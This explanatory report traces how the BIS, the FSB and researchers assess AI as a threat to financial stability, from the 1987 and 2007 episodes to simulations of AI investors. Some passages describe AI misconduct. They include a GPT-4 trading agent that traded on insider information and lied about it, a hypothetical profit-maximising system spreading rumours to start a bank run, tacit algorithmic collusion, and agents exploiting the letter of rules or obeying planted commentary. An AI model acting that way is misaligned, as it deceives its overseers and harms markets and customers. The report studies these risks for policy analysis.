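# The Bank for International Settlements on AI, financial stability and systemic risk

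## The BIS, systemic risk and the computer-driven crashes before 2024

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank whose owners and customers are central banks. It also hosts their meetings and has a research department that studies threats to the financial system. Since 2024 its economists and managers have written repeatedly about artificial intelligence (AI) as one of those threats. They worry that financial firms will come to depend on the same few models and suppliers, and that nobody will be able to explain the models' decisions. More recently they have written about AI-assisted cyber attacks and the debt that finances new data centres.

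The risk that AI poses to financial stability is partly an old one. Computers following simple rules contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987, and in August 2007 a group of hedge funds with similar trading models lost money over the same three days. When economists began to think about AI, these two episodes were the closest thing they had to direct evidence.

### The BIS and the Financial Stability Board

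The BIS dates from 1930. Sixty-three central banks and monetary authorities own its shares and vote at its general meetings, and their countries produce about 95% of world GDP. Its Banking Department helps central banks manage their gold and foreign exchange reserves, while its Monetary and Economic Department does research, including most of the bank's work on AI. The BIS does not supervise commercial banks and cannot make rules for them.

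The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is also based in Basel and is easy to confuse with the BIS. The Group of Twenty (G20) governments created it in 2009, after the financial crisis, out of an older and weaker body, the Financial Stability Forum. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) gives it the job of coordinating national financial authorities and the international bodies that write financial standards, and of looking for weaknesses in the global financial system. The BIS houses the FSB's secretariat of about 40 people and, under the FSB's 2025 articles of association, funds it, alongside voluntary contributions from members. The BIS is also one of the FSB's many members, but the FSB is a separate association under Swiss law, and its secretary general owes his duty to the FSB alone.

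Under its articles, the FSB's decisions are not binding, and members can withdraw from any activity that conflicts with their own laws. Members do commit to applying international standards and reviewing one another's progress, so an FSB recommendation carries some weight, but it takes effect only where a national authority acts on it.

The FSB's decision-making body, the Plenary, includes representatives of finance ministries, market regulators and central banks from 25 jurisdictions, and it adopts reports by consensus. American, Chinese and EU officials can therefore each object to a report on AI before the FSB adopts it. This makes FSB reports cautious, but also harder to dismiss as one economist's opinion.

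### Whose views a BIS text carries

BIS publications differ a good deal in standing, and press coverage that begins "the BIS warns" can refer to any of them.

The *Annual Economic Report* presents the BIS's own views. The BIS describes the report as its main economic review of the year, and the disclaimer on the *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) distances only the member central banks from its contents.

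Almost everything else the BIS publishes appears under the names of individual authors. Its Working Papers (technical studies), Bulletins (short notes on current events) and Quarterly Review special features carry a notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily those of the BIS. The same applies to BIS Papers, a series that collects contributions from central bankers and staff. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), the working paper behind much of the AI debate, had five authors, two of whom worked at universities and not at the BIS.

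Speeches are harder to classify. The BIS website reproduces speeches by officials of other institutions, such as Sarah Breeden's Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, with a note that the views are the speaker's. When the BIS economist Leonardo Gambacorta spoke on AI and financial stability in Frankfurt in 2025, his slides carried a similar note. *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (2026), a speech given in Mumbai by the BIS's General Manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, has no disclaimer, but its wording follows the same hierarchy. He said "we" when describing the scenarios in the *Annual Economic Report*, and credited working papers and Bulletins to their authors. A speech by the head of the institution is probably best read as close to its official position, ranking just below the annual report.

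### What counts as systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by some impairment of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy, meaning production, jobs and incomes. The International Monetary Fund, the FSB and the BIS agreed on this definition for the G20 after the 2008 crisis, and the BIS paper *Systemic risk* repeats it. Even a steep fall in share prices does not meet the definition by itself, nor does a bank's large loss on a bad model if it harms only its shareholders.

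The FSB's Financial Stability Surveillance Framework, published in September 2021, separates shocks, which are the events that set off trouble, from vulnerabilities, which are the weaknesses already there when a shock comes. A footnote in the FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the framework's definition of a vulnerability as a property of the financial system that reflects a build-up of imbalances, may make a shock more likely, and can turn a shock into a disruption of the system. The framework defines financial stability as the system's capacity to withstand shocks without disruptions bad enough to hurt the real economy.

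The distinction matters for AI because authorities can rarely predict shocks but can, in principle, measure vulnerabilities in advance. The framework also sorts vulnerabilities by whether they might become material now, in the next two to three years, or later. A claim that AI could destabilise markets once most funds use it belongs in one of the later groups, so the lack of instability to date does not refute it.

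Procyclicality is behaviour that makes booms bigger and downturns deeper. In its April 2009 report on the subject, the Financial Stability Forum described it as positive feedback between finance and the real economy. For instance, lenders relax their standards when house prices rise, which pushes prices up further, and then cut credit when prices fall and borrowers need it most. Each lender may be acting sensibly given its own balance sheet. The same kind of feedback can occur in a single market within hours.

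### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, the best-known index of American shares, fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. A popular trading technique called portfolio insurance made the fall worse, though economists have never agreed by how much.

Portfolio insurance promised pension funds that they could own shares and still limit their losses. The fund chose a floor, a value below which its portfolio should not drop, and a computer program worked out how much to hold in shares at any moment. Fischer Black and Robert Jones described a simple version in *Simplifying Portfolio Insurance* (1987):

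shares held = *m* × (portfolio value − floor)

where *m* is a fixed multiple. Take a fund worth $100 million with a floor of $80 million and a multiple of 3. It holds $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If shares fall 10%, the portfolio drops to $94 million, the gap above the floor shrinks to $14 million, and the formula allows only $42 million in shares. The fund still has $54 million of them, so it must sell $12 million, more than a fifth of what it holds. If shares then fall another 5%, it must sell about $4 million more.

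For one fund this works well enough. The trouble came when many funds ran similar rules in the same market:

1. Share prices fell, and the programs called for smaller shareholdings.
2. The funds sold stock index futures in Chicago, contracts on the future value of a whole share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares.
3. The selling pushed futures below the value of the underlying shares. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the shares in New York, which carried the pressure from one market to the other.
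4. Share prices fell again, and the programs called for more sales.

The Brady Commission, the presidential task force that investigated the crash, reported in January 1988 that portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. The market fell by about 10% between the Wednesday and the Friday before the crash. The commission estimated that the programs should have sold at least $12 billion of shares in response, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders knew over the weekend that a large backlog of sell orders remained, which gave them a reason to sell first. On the Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures worth about $4 billion, over 40% of the day's futures volume excluding market makers.

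In the FSB's later terms, the shock was a run of bad economic news in mid-October, and the vulnerability was the large amount of money managed by one kind of rule. The rule was procyclical in both directions because funds following it sold as prices fell and bought more as prices rose, as they had between January and August, when the Dow gained more than 40%. Similar programs received the same prices and produced similar orders, so funds could make the same trades without watching or imitating each other. Economists use the term herding for many firms making the same trades at the same time, and in this case the cause was uniform models.

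Richard Roll, in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 of them fell by more than 20% that month. Many had little or no computerised trading, and the countries that had it did somewhat better on average. This is strong evidence against the view that computerised trading caused the crash. It is weaker evidence against the feedback explanation, which requires only that computerised trading amplified the crash in the United States.

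Portfolio insurance covered only a few per cent of the American stock market, which seems too little to move prices by a fifth. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990), by Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, offers an explanation. In its model, other investors cannot tell whether a seller has bad news or is only following a formula. They mistake mechanical selling for informed selling, lower their estimates of what shares are worth, and decline to buy. A modest amount of automatic selling can then cause a crash, but the effect is much smaller if the sellers announce beforehand that they are trading on a formula. Leland had helped to invent portfolio insurance, so he was not neutral, but the argument has lasted. It implies that the danger from automated trading depends partly on how much other investors know about it.

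The crash nearly became systemic in the strict sense. On the Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearing house, which collects money from losing traders and passes it to winning ones, was hours late in paying two brokers about $1.5 billion, and rumours spread that it might fail. The Federal Reserve said it was ready to supply cash to the financial system and pressed banks to keep lending to brokers. No recession followed. Exchanges later introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, interrupting the loop between steps 4 and 1.

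### August 2007

The second episode went almost unnoticed outside the hedge fund industry. Quantitative equity funds use statistical models to pick shares. They buy those the model rates as underpriced and bet against those it rates as overpriced, aiming to make money whether the market rises or falls. From 7 to 9 August 2007, many of the best-known funds suffered losses far larger than any in their records. Goldman Sachs and a few outside investors put $3 billion into one of the bank's funds to steady it. The American stock market as a whole rose slightly that week.

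Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) investigated in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so the two simulated a simple strategy that many of the funds resembled. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against shares that did better, in proportion to the difference:

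weight of share *i* = −(return of share *i* − average return) ÷ number of shares

The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on the Tuesday, 2.83% on the Wednesday and 2.86% on the Thursday, then gained 5.92% on the Friday. Funds magnified such returns with borrowed money. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, the three-day loss was about 27%.

Prices would not have rebounded quickly if the funds had been wrong about the companies. Khandani and Lo inferred that one or more large funds had closed their positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned and raised those of shares they had all bet against. The similar funds then took losses, hit their own risk limits and closed positions too.

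Khandani and Lo also explained why the funds had become fragile. Their simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, before trading costs, but only 0.13% a day by 2007, as more money went into the same trades. Funds borrowed more to keep their returns up, so smaller losses could force them to sell.

This evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo called their account a hypothesis. They never saw the funds' trades or identified the first seller. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless the funds held much the same positions. The episode is a closer parallel to AI than the 1987 crash is, because each firm had built its own sophisticated model, in secret and in competition with the others, and they had still converged. Circuit breakers would not have helped, since the index that triggers them hardly moved.

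### What regulators and scholars believed before 2024

The FSB published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* in November 2017. Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. By then financial firms were using them to judge borrowers' credit, answer customers, manage portfolios and comply with regulation. The FSB expected benefits from faster and cheaper processing of information. It worried mainly that firms would depend on a few technology companies outside the reach of financial regulators, and that models nobody could interpret would make losses hard to foresee or explain.

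The FSB anticipated much of the later debate when it reasoned that a shock to data could affect even thousands of legally independent institutions as though they were one, if they all relied on that data and used similar algorithms. A regulator who checked each firm separately would miss this risk. The FSB had little data on how widely firms used the technology and presented its analysis as preliminary.

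Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey, then both at MIT, went further in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). Deep learning, which underlies today's chatbots, is machine learning that uses many-layered networks of simple computing units. They argued that its wide adoption would make the financial system more uniform and more interconnected, because firms would train models on the same large datasets, buy them from the same vendors, and rely on developers who had trained in the same places. Supervisors could not easily spot this convergence, since even the people who build deep learning models struggle to explain why a given input produced a given output. Gensler and Bailey also expected existing rules on financial models to fall short because they were written when models used simpler statistics.

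They described what could happen as adoption spread, but did not estimate how likely it was or how large the damage might be. Their argument gained a bigger audience when Gensler became chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that, without intervention, it was "nearly unavoidable" that AI would cause a financial crisis within a decade.

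The economists Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, circulated the first version of a paper on AI and financial stability in September 2023. In the June 2024 revision, they began their list of dangers with malicious use, misinformation and misalignment rather than uniformity. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues its set goal in ways that its users, the law or society did not intend. Portfolio insurance in 1987 had no equivalent of these three dangers, since a fixed selling formula cannot devise its own strategy. They thanked three BIS economists, Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti, for comments on the paper. Aldasoro and colleagues published their own account, also in June 2024, in which they cited the 1987 crash as an early case of computer-driven herding and argued that machine learning had compounded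 the risk.

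## June 2024: how BIS economists said AI could destabilise markets, and how the claim has been tested

Aldasoro and colleagues gave less than three pages of their June 2024 working paper to financial stability, plus an appendix on AI agents. They collected what earlier studies implied about the subject and sorted it by technology, from simple trading rules to machine learning, generative AI and agents, without adding new data or a formal model. Most of the experiments that test their claims came later.

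### How separate firms come to make the same trades

Like Gensler and Bailey, the BIS economists begin their account of machine learning with shared data. A large data collection costs less per item than a small one, so a few producers, such as the big technology companies, supply the datasets on which many firms train their models. Training on the same data raises the risk that firms will behave uniformly and procyclically.

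Firms may also use similar optimisation algorithms, which search for the best forecast or trade, without knowing that their rivals do. Aldasoro and colleagues called this "model herding" and cited the hedge fund losses of August 2007 as an example. Algorithms that respond to a signal at once can contribute to sudden crashes and leave a market short of buyers when they are most needed. Buying models from the same outside suppliers increases the overlap. Links between institutions might also create new kinds of failure, but the paper mentions these in only one sentence and describes none.

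Even loosely similar models can matter a good deal. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a BIS calculation. Suppose that *N* funds each place a buy or sell order every day. The size of each order has a standard deviation of *s*, and any two funds' orders have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the total is the sum of *N* terms for the single funds and *N*(*N* − 1) terms for the pairs, which gives:

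standard deviation of total orders = *s* × √(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*))

With 100 funds and an *s* of $1 million, the total has a standard deviation of only $10 million if the orders are unrelated, because most purchases and sales cancel out. The standard deviation rises to about $55 million at a correlation of 0.3 and $100 million at 1. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice by comparing two funds, gives about $24 million.

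Adding more funds would not solve the problem. With unrelated orders, going from 100 funds to 1,000 cuts the standard deviation of the average order from $100,000 to about $32,000. With a correlation of 0.3, it stays at about $550,000. A supervisor who examined any single fund would see the same $1 million standard deviation in every case. The formula covers only orders; how far they move prices depends on who is willing to take the other side.

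### Opacity and generative AI

Aldasoro and colleagues warned that because machine learning models are hard to interpret, regulators might not spot market manipulation or systemic risk in time. If ten funds sell the same bonds within a minute, for instance, they may be colluding, reacting sensibly to news, or running models with a common flaw. Each case calls for a different response, but regulators may not be able to tell from the trades alone which one they face.

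Supervisors could use AI too, but drawing on earlier work by Danielsson and Uthemann, Aldasoro and colleagues saw obstacles to using it to protect the financial system as a whole. Crises are rare and each one differs from the last, so a model has little to learn from. A new policy also changes the behaviour the model learned from. "Maintain financial stability" is too vague a goal for a machine to optimise, and a machine that did optimise it might use methods society would reject. Aldasoro and colleagues thought future systems might overcome some of these obstacles by learning from detailed transaction data and simulated crises.

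Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, adds two problems. It lets firms use unconventional data, but these often cover only a few years, so decisions based on them may fail in rare, extreme conditions. It also gives financial advice, but many advice services are likely to run on the same few models, so their customers could receive much the same recommendations.

Aldasoro and colleagues expected three features of generative AI to make all this worse: automaticity (it increasingly acts without a person's approval), speed (it can decide in fractions of a second) and ubiquity (it spreads through many parts of the economy at once). They did not estimate how much difference any of these would make.

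### What the BIS adopted as its own view

The BIS took up part of this argument in its annual report that month. The report's third chapter, *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), is mostly about productivity, inflation and how central banks could use AI, but one paragraph deals with herding. If market participants rely on "the same handful of algorithms", and these act without human intervention and faster than people can, they could make markets more volatile and more procyclical. The BIS said this could happen through herding, cash hoarding, runs and fire sales, in which firms must sell quickly at poor prices. It added that similar algorithms might collude even if nobody had trained or told them to, and that AI could speed up the launch of financial products that few people understand.

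The chapter includes a table of risks adapted from the working paper. Aldasoro and colleagues had given AI agents their own row, which listed misalignment as a threat to financial stability. The BIS dropped that row, and the chapter presents agents mainly as tools that could help consumers find products. The working paper had also listed lack of explainability among the stability risks of machine learning. The BIS moved it to the general challenges and connected it with discrimination, privacy and legal risk.

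The BIS did not explain these choices. Agents were at an early stage, and Aldasoro and colleagues noted that prototypes existed mainly for writing software. Still, the warning about misaligned agents came from five economists rather than from the institution, which warned in 2024 about uniform models.

### Agents with narrow goals

They argue that if a firm gives a capable agent a single goal, such as profit, the agent will disregard anything that nobody has spelled out, including things an ethical person would consider unprompted, such as not pushing risk onto others or destabilising the market. Explicit rules help only partly, because the agent may become extremely good at obeying their letter while defeating their purpose.

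Few of the people selling futures in October 1987 can have held back for the sake of financial stability, so an AI agent that failed to do so would be no different from most human traders. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, revised July 2025) gave a better reason to treat agents as a separate problem. Regulators influence people through rewards and punishments, which have little effect on an algorithm that responds only to its set objective. A supervisor then has to watch both the banker and the system the banker is supposed to control. Danielsson and Uthemann also doubted that human approval of each decision would last, since people cannot follow trading at machine speed and firms that drop the check gain an advantage.

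Aldasoro and colleagues cited a 2023 simulation by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn as an early example of agents getting around rules. A language model, GPT-4, acted as a stock trader under pressure to make money. It received inside information, traded on it despite knowing that this was illegal, and then lied about it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current agents would do the same. The example also fits the argument imperfectly, because the model broke the law rather than finding a loophole, and insider trading by one agent is hardly a systemic risk.

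Later work on collusion fits the claim better. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in May 2026, reviews experiments in which simple learning algorithms kept profits above the competitive level without communicating. The experiments simulated product markets, auctions and securities markets. Sara Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that language models setting prices did the same. Competition law usually targets agreements between rivals, which algorithms that never communicate do not make. However, these agents earned extra profit at their customers' expense and did not cause a market crash.

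To connect AI agents with systemic risk, Aldasoro and colleagues asked in their appendix whether the 2008 financial crisis would have been worse if such agents had been active in the economy. They took six causes of the crisis from the research literature and considered how agents might have affected each.

- **Poor risk assessment.** Agents might have taken in more information, but their assessments could have been correlated, biased or open to manipulation.
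- **Poor risk-sharing.** They expected little effect, except perhaps even more complicated ways of packaging loans into securities.
- **Complexity that hampered regulators.** Agents would have added to it, though regulators might have had agents too.
- **Weak oversight of rating agencies.** Again they expected little effect, and agents might have made oversight easier to expand.
- **Links between institutions.** Agents could have interacted worldwide in ways that nobody could see, or, if their behaviour was uncorrelated, spotted dangerous links beforehand.
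- **Bad incentives.** Agents might have served the public interest better than financial professionals did, or worse.

The BIS economists concluded that widespread use of AI agents could raise the risk of a crisis. But four of the six entries point to both higher and lower risk, and the conclusion rests on a judgement that in 2024 AI systems learned from similar data, their workings were mostly opaque, and alignment was largely unsolved. Much of the conclusion would reverse if those three assessments were different.

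### Why faster investors could make runs more likely

Danielsson and Uthemann made their own argument more precise with a model of a run. After a shock, each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. Running pays nothing. Staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if no crisis follows. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds the strength of the financial system, so everyone has to guess both how strong the system is and what the others will do. In the simplest version, a crisis follows whenever the system's strength is below *c*/*b*. AI changes this in three ways:

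- Better private information leaves the threshold where it was but makes behaviour more uniform. Nearly everyone stays when the system is above the threshold, and nearly everyone runs when it is below.
- Common information gives investors something to coordinate on, so the same economic conditions can produce either calm or a run.
- Speed raises the threshold itself. Suppose AI investors always get out in time, human investors do so with probability *p*, and AI makes up a fraction *μ* of the market. The threshold becomes (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*].

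To illustrate the last point with invented numbers, suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6. The threshold is 0.30 with only human investors and 0.40 when AI runs half the market. A system with a strength of 0.35 would survive the shock in the first case and collapse in the second.

Danielsson and Uthemann expected AI to smooth out small daily fluctuations while making extreme events worse. They added that firms come to trust AI on routine tasks, where data are plentiful, and may then depend on it in a crisis, where it is least reliable. All of this follows from assuming that AI investors are better informed, faster and more alike than people. The speed of AI investors is hard to dispute, and experiments can test whether they are more alike.

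### The ECB simulations of May 2026

Anand and colleagues placed AI investors in a closely related game about a mutual fund. Fifty investors hold one share each, and 30 of them can redeem early for 1. Those who stay receive up to 2 × *θ*, where *θ* is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. The fund must sell assets worth 1.25 for each 1 it pays out, and the investors who stay bear that loss. When *θ* is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others redeem, and about 0.79 if all 29 others do. Whatever the others do, it is best to redeem when *θ* is below 0.5 and to stay when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, a full run and no run are both self-fulfilling.

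The researchers tested two kinds of AI as investors. The first used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which each program keeps running scores for redeeming and for staying, and adjusts them after every payoff. These programs practised for 500,000 rounds. The other investors were 30 separate runs of DeepSeek's language model R1, which received a written description of the game and decided whether to redeem or stay without practice.

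Both kinds behaved as theory predicts when the economy was very weak or very strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs all redeemed below a *θ* of about 0.56 and all stayed above it. The language models split, although they were copies of one model with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. Their written reasoning showed that they split because some copies assumed the others would stay, some assumed they would redeem, and some gave even odds. Nothing in the instructions favoured one assumption, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the answer.

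Anand and colleagues then added default risk by making *θ* the probability that the fund would pay off, while keeping the average return unchanged. The language models' decisions hardly changed. The Q-learning programs redeemed at almost every level of *θ*, even where staying was better whatever the others did. Each default lowered a program's score for staying. Once that score fell below the score for redeeming, the program rarely tried staying again, so it never corrected for the bad luck. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which avoids even cold stoves after being burned by a hot one.

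This is a mixed result for the BIS economists' claim. Identical language models did not act identically, which counts against the simple idea that uniform models behave uniformly. But the Q-learning programs, each with its own scores, converged on the same harmful choice, much as model herding would predict. The language models also ran on the fund when each received a slightly different private estimate of *θ*. They settled on a common cut-off and redeemed below it, including in conditions where the fund would have been sound if everyone had stayed.

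The setting is also artificial, with no market prices, no borrowed money and no manager who can suspend redemptions or switch off a program that sells in a healthy economy. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and what triggers it, but not how often those conditions occur in real markets or how many firms let such systems act unsupervised. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation study, explicitly warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

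The two groups disagree about remedies. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a shorter article for the ECB, that circuit breakers might help curb mass redemptions. Danielsson and Uthemann feared that AI would anticipate such rules and trade around them in other markets. They preferred central bank lending that starts automatically after a price fall of a known size, because it would remove the appeal of strategies that pay only if prices fall further. Neither proposal has yet been tested in a real AI-driven run.

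### Language models as traders

Other researchers have put language models into simulated markets with prices. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices typically stayed near the asset's true value, without the booms and busts that human subjects produce in similar experiments. The agents also finished with more similar amounts of money than people do, which suggests that their strategies varied less. But in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), mispricing ranged from almost none with DeepSeek V3 to severe bubbles with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

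Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Their co-authors include Andrew Lo, who had investigated the hedge fund losses of 2007. The team gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that a gap between price and true value could explain. The rest of each decision was correlated across models, and more strongly among the more capable ones. Pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than pairs from different companies, so buying from several suppliers may offer less protection than it seems.

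Their figures imply an average correlation of just under 0.5. If that correlation held for whole orders, the standard deviation in the example of 100 funds above would be about $70 million instead of $10 million. The 21 pairs they compared all come from the same seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

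Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market. Prices tracked the true value more closely as the models' share grew, so correlation between the agents did no harm as long as they had good information. The researchers then showed every agent the same eight comments, all of which said the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 42% of orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how far the agents obeyed a planted source. Each market contained only one family of models, so the experiment does not show how much a mixture would have helped.

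Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, did use a mixture, with five agents from each of three model families. They changed only how they presented a company's news. When a layoff announcement came with an explanation, agents built on models from the French company Mistral traded at 75% of their opportunities instead of 14%, and their share of the orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. A regulator with a complete list of the models that firms had installed would have missed this shift, because it appeared only in the orders.

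## The FSB report of November 2024 compared with the BIS, and the search for data

No authority had such a list when the FSB published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2024. Some national regulators had data on the firms they supervised, but they collected it irregularly and from narrow groups. Estimates of adoption also varied widely. In a voluntary British survey, 72% of the financial firms that answered used machine learning in 2022, whereas a US Census Bureau survey put AI use in the financial sector below 7% in June 2024. The British sample was skewed towards large firms, and 58% of those invited did not reply. The American survey counted only AI that firms used to produce goods and services. Like the BIS economists five months earlier, the FSB had little evidence of how firms were using AI when it assessed the possible effects on the financial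 system.

### The vulnerabilities on the FSB's list

The FSB identified four vulnerabilities that could increase systemic risk: provider concentration, correlated markets, cyber attacks, and a combined category of model risk, data quality and governance.

Model risk is the danger of losses from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. A bank can check a traditional credit model by comparing the defaults it predicted with those that occurred. A language model produces text, for which error rates are harder to calculate, and its false statements can sound certain. If the developer does not disclose the training data, the bank cannot check the data. The FSB noted that large errors may be more likely in a crisis, when a firm most needs to find and correct them quickly.

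The FSB discussed fraud, disinformation and misalignment separately. Criminals can use fake voices and video to pass a bank's identity checks. The FSB expected criminals to gain more from generative AI in the short run than banks would, because banks adopt new tools cautiously and fakes are easier to make than to detect. False reports could set off a bank run or a sudden crash. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably AI-generated, seems to have briefly moved American share prices. As a hypothetical example of misalignment, the FSB described a system told to maximise profit that bets against a bank's shares and then spreads false rumours to start a run on the bank.

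It also covered longer-term risks. More borrowers may default on their loans if AI displaces skilled workers, and a financial system that depends on AI will also depend on the electricity that data centres need.

### How dependence on a few providers could become systemic

Training a large language model costs too much for most financial firms, so they generally use one that a technology company has already trained. Adapting and running it takes specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which firms buy or rent from a cloud provider. The big cloud providers also train their own models and distribute other developers' models, so a bank may get its computing power, model and software tools from one company. It may also depend on a cloud provider it has no contract with, because many specialist AI vendors run their products on the same few clouds.

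In 2024 the FSB considered chips the most concentrated part of this supply chain and model training the most competitive. It thought some concentration was hard to avoid, since these businesses become more efficient as they grow. It also listed forces that could make the market for language models more concentrated or more competitive.

Five of these factors favour concentration. Training is expensive, and a customer that has designed its systems around one model may find it costly to switch. Chips are scarce, which helps companies that already have them. Large technology companies have invested heavily in the leading AI laboratories. Some companies supply several layers of the chain. If customers want one model that handles text, images and sound, only a few companies may be able to build it.

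Four forces work against concentration. Open models, which firms can download and run themselves, are improving. Chip makers may face more competition, and customers may prefer cheaper models that specialise in one task. New designs may also need less computing power. In the transformer, the design behind most language models, doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. The FSB cited a newer design in which the computation only doubles.

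By October 2025 both sets of forces had grown stronger, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model at low cost, and six of the top 25 language models on one public leaderboard had open-source licences. But cloud providers were expanding into chips and data, and bundling their services in ways that could discourage customers from using competitors' products.

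The FSB argued that the danger a provider poses to the financial system depends on concentration, but also on how widely firms use AI, how critical the service is, and whether they can replace it. A service is critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its most important operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Staff can write memos themselves if a drafting model breaks down, but a bank that loses the model that screens card payments for fraud may have to block honest payments or let fraudulent ones through. A second provider helps only if the bank can switch in time and the two providers do not rely on the same cloud.

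An example with invented numbers shows why sharing a provider matters even if it causes no extra failures. Suppose 20 banks each depend on an AI service that fails on one day in 100. If they use 20 unrelated services, five or more banks will lose theirs on the same day about once in 2,000 years. If they all use one service, all 20 will lose it together three or four times a year, though each bank has as many outages as before. A large provider may be more reliable than a small one, and the FSB accepted that relying on one provider can sometimes improve resilience. But even if the shared service failed a tenth as often, all 20 banks would still lose it at once about every three years.

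The FSB could not say how close the financial system was to this position. Banks, insurers and asset managers already used AI in lending, claims and portfolio management, but nobody knew how much those activities depended on it. Most firms seemed cautious about generative AI, but the FSB thought it could still become critical in a less obvious way, through tools that help programmers write code. If many firms built and maintained their payment and loan software with the same few tools, they could come to share a weakness even if no language model handled payments.

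### Where the BIS and the FSB differ

The FSB and the BIS make much the same argument about correlated markets, but the FSB attached more conditions. It said that language models would have little effect on correlation if firms used them mainly for internal tasks such as drafting documents, training staff and finding information, but that the danger would grow if firms used them to design investment strategies or manage risk. It also said that AI could make markets more diverse if it helps firms tailor strategies to individual clients or brings in new kinds of investors.

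The FSB also described two ways automation could make matters worse. A "kill switch" shuts down a firm's automated system when something goes wrong. This protects the firm, but if many trading firms use their switches at once, their buy orders disappear together and prices may fall further. Companies also increasingly use software to manage their cash, and if it reacts in real time to bad news about a bank or to better interest rates elsewhere, many large depositors could withdraw their deposits at the same time.

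The table lists only the points on which the 2024 texts differ.

| Theme | BIS, June 2024 | FSB, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Brief treatment, largely as a reason why firms' models resemble each other | A vulnerability in its own right, with forces that raise and lower it |
| Uniform models | Emphasis on herding, runs and fire sales | Adds kill switches and automated depositors; customised strategies may lower correlation |
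| AI agents | Working paper asks how they would have affected the 2008 crisis; annual report presents them mainly as consumer tools | No separate analysis, but misalignment is on the list |
| Artificial general intelligence | Working paper discusses it as a speculative prospect | No discussion |
| Policy | Working paper starts from general principles for governing AI; annual report wants central banks to share data and tools | Starts from existing financial rules and looks for gaps |

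Artificial general intelligence means AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Five economists writing in their own names could speculate about it more easily than a body that adopts its reports by consensus. The FSB did, however, tell the G20's governments that misaligned AI systems could harm financial stability, whereas the BIS's annual report had dropped its economists' warning about misalignment.

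Neither body called for new binding rules for AI in finance. Aldasoro and colleagues proposed updating financial regulation using widely accepted principles such as transparency, accountability and human oversight. The FSB pointed out that existing rules require firms to manage cyber, operational, model and supplier risks. It suggested that authorities collect better data, check whether those rules cover the vulnerabilities it had found, and improve their own skills. In one survey of 64 financial regulators, most reported a shortage of skills in data science and essential information technology.

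The FSB report drew on BIS work, so the agreement between the two bodies is not independent confirmation. The FSB cited page 15 of the BIS working paper when it wrote that the greater "automaticity, speed, and ubiquity" of generative AI could amplify several vulnerabilities. It also cited the BIS annual report, several other BIS papers, and Danielsson and Uthemann, whose work the BIS economists had also used. The FSB report shows that officials from many countries found the reasoning plausible, but it adds little new evidence that the reasoning is correct.

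### What authorities can measure

South Africa, which chaired the G20 in 2025, asked the FSB how authorities could monitor AI in finance. The FSB surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, mostly through surveys of firms. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none collected it more often.

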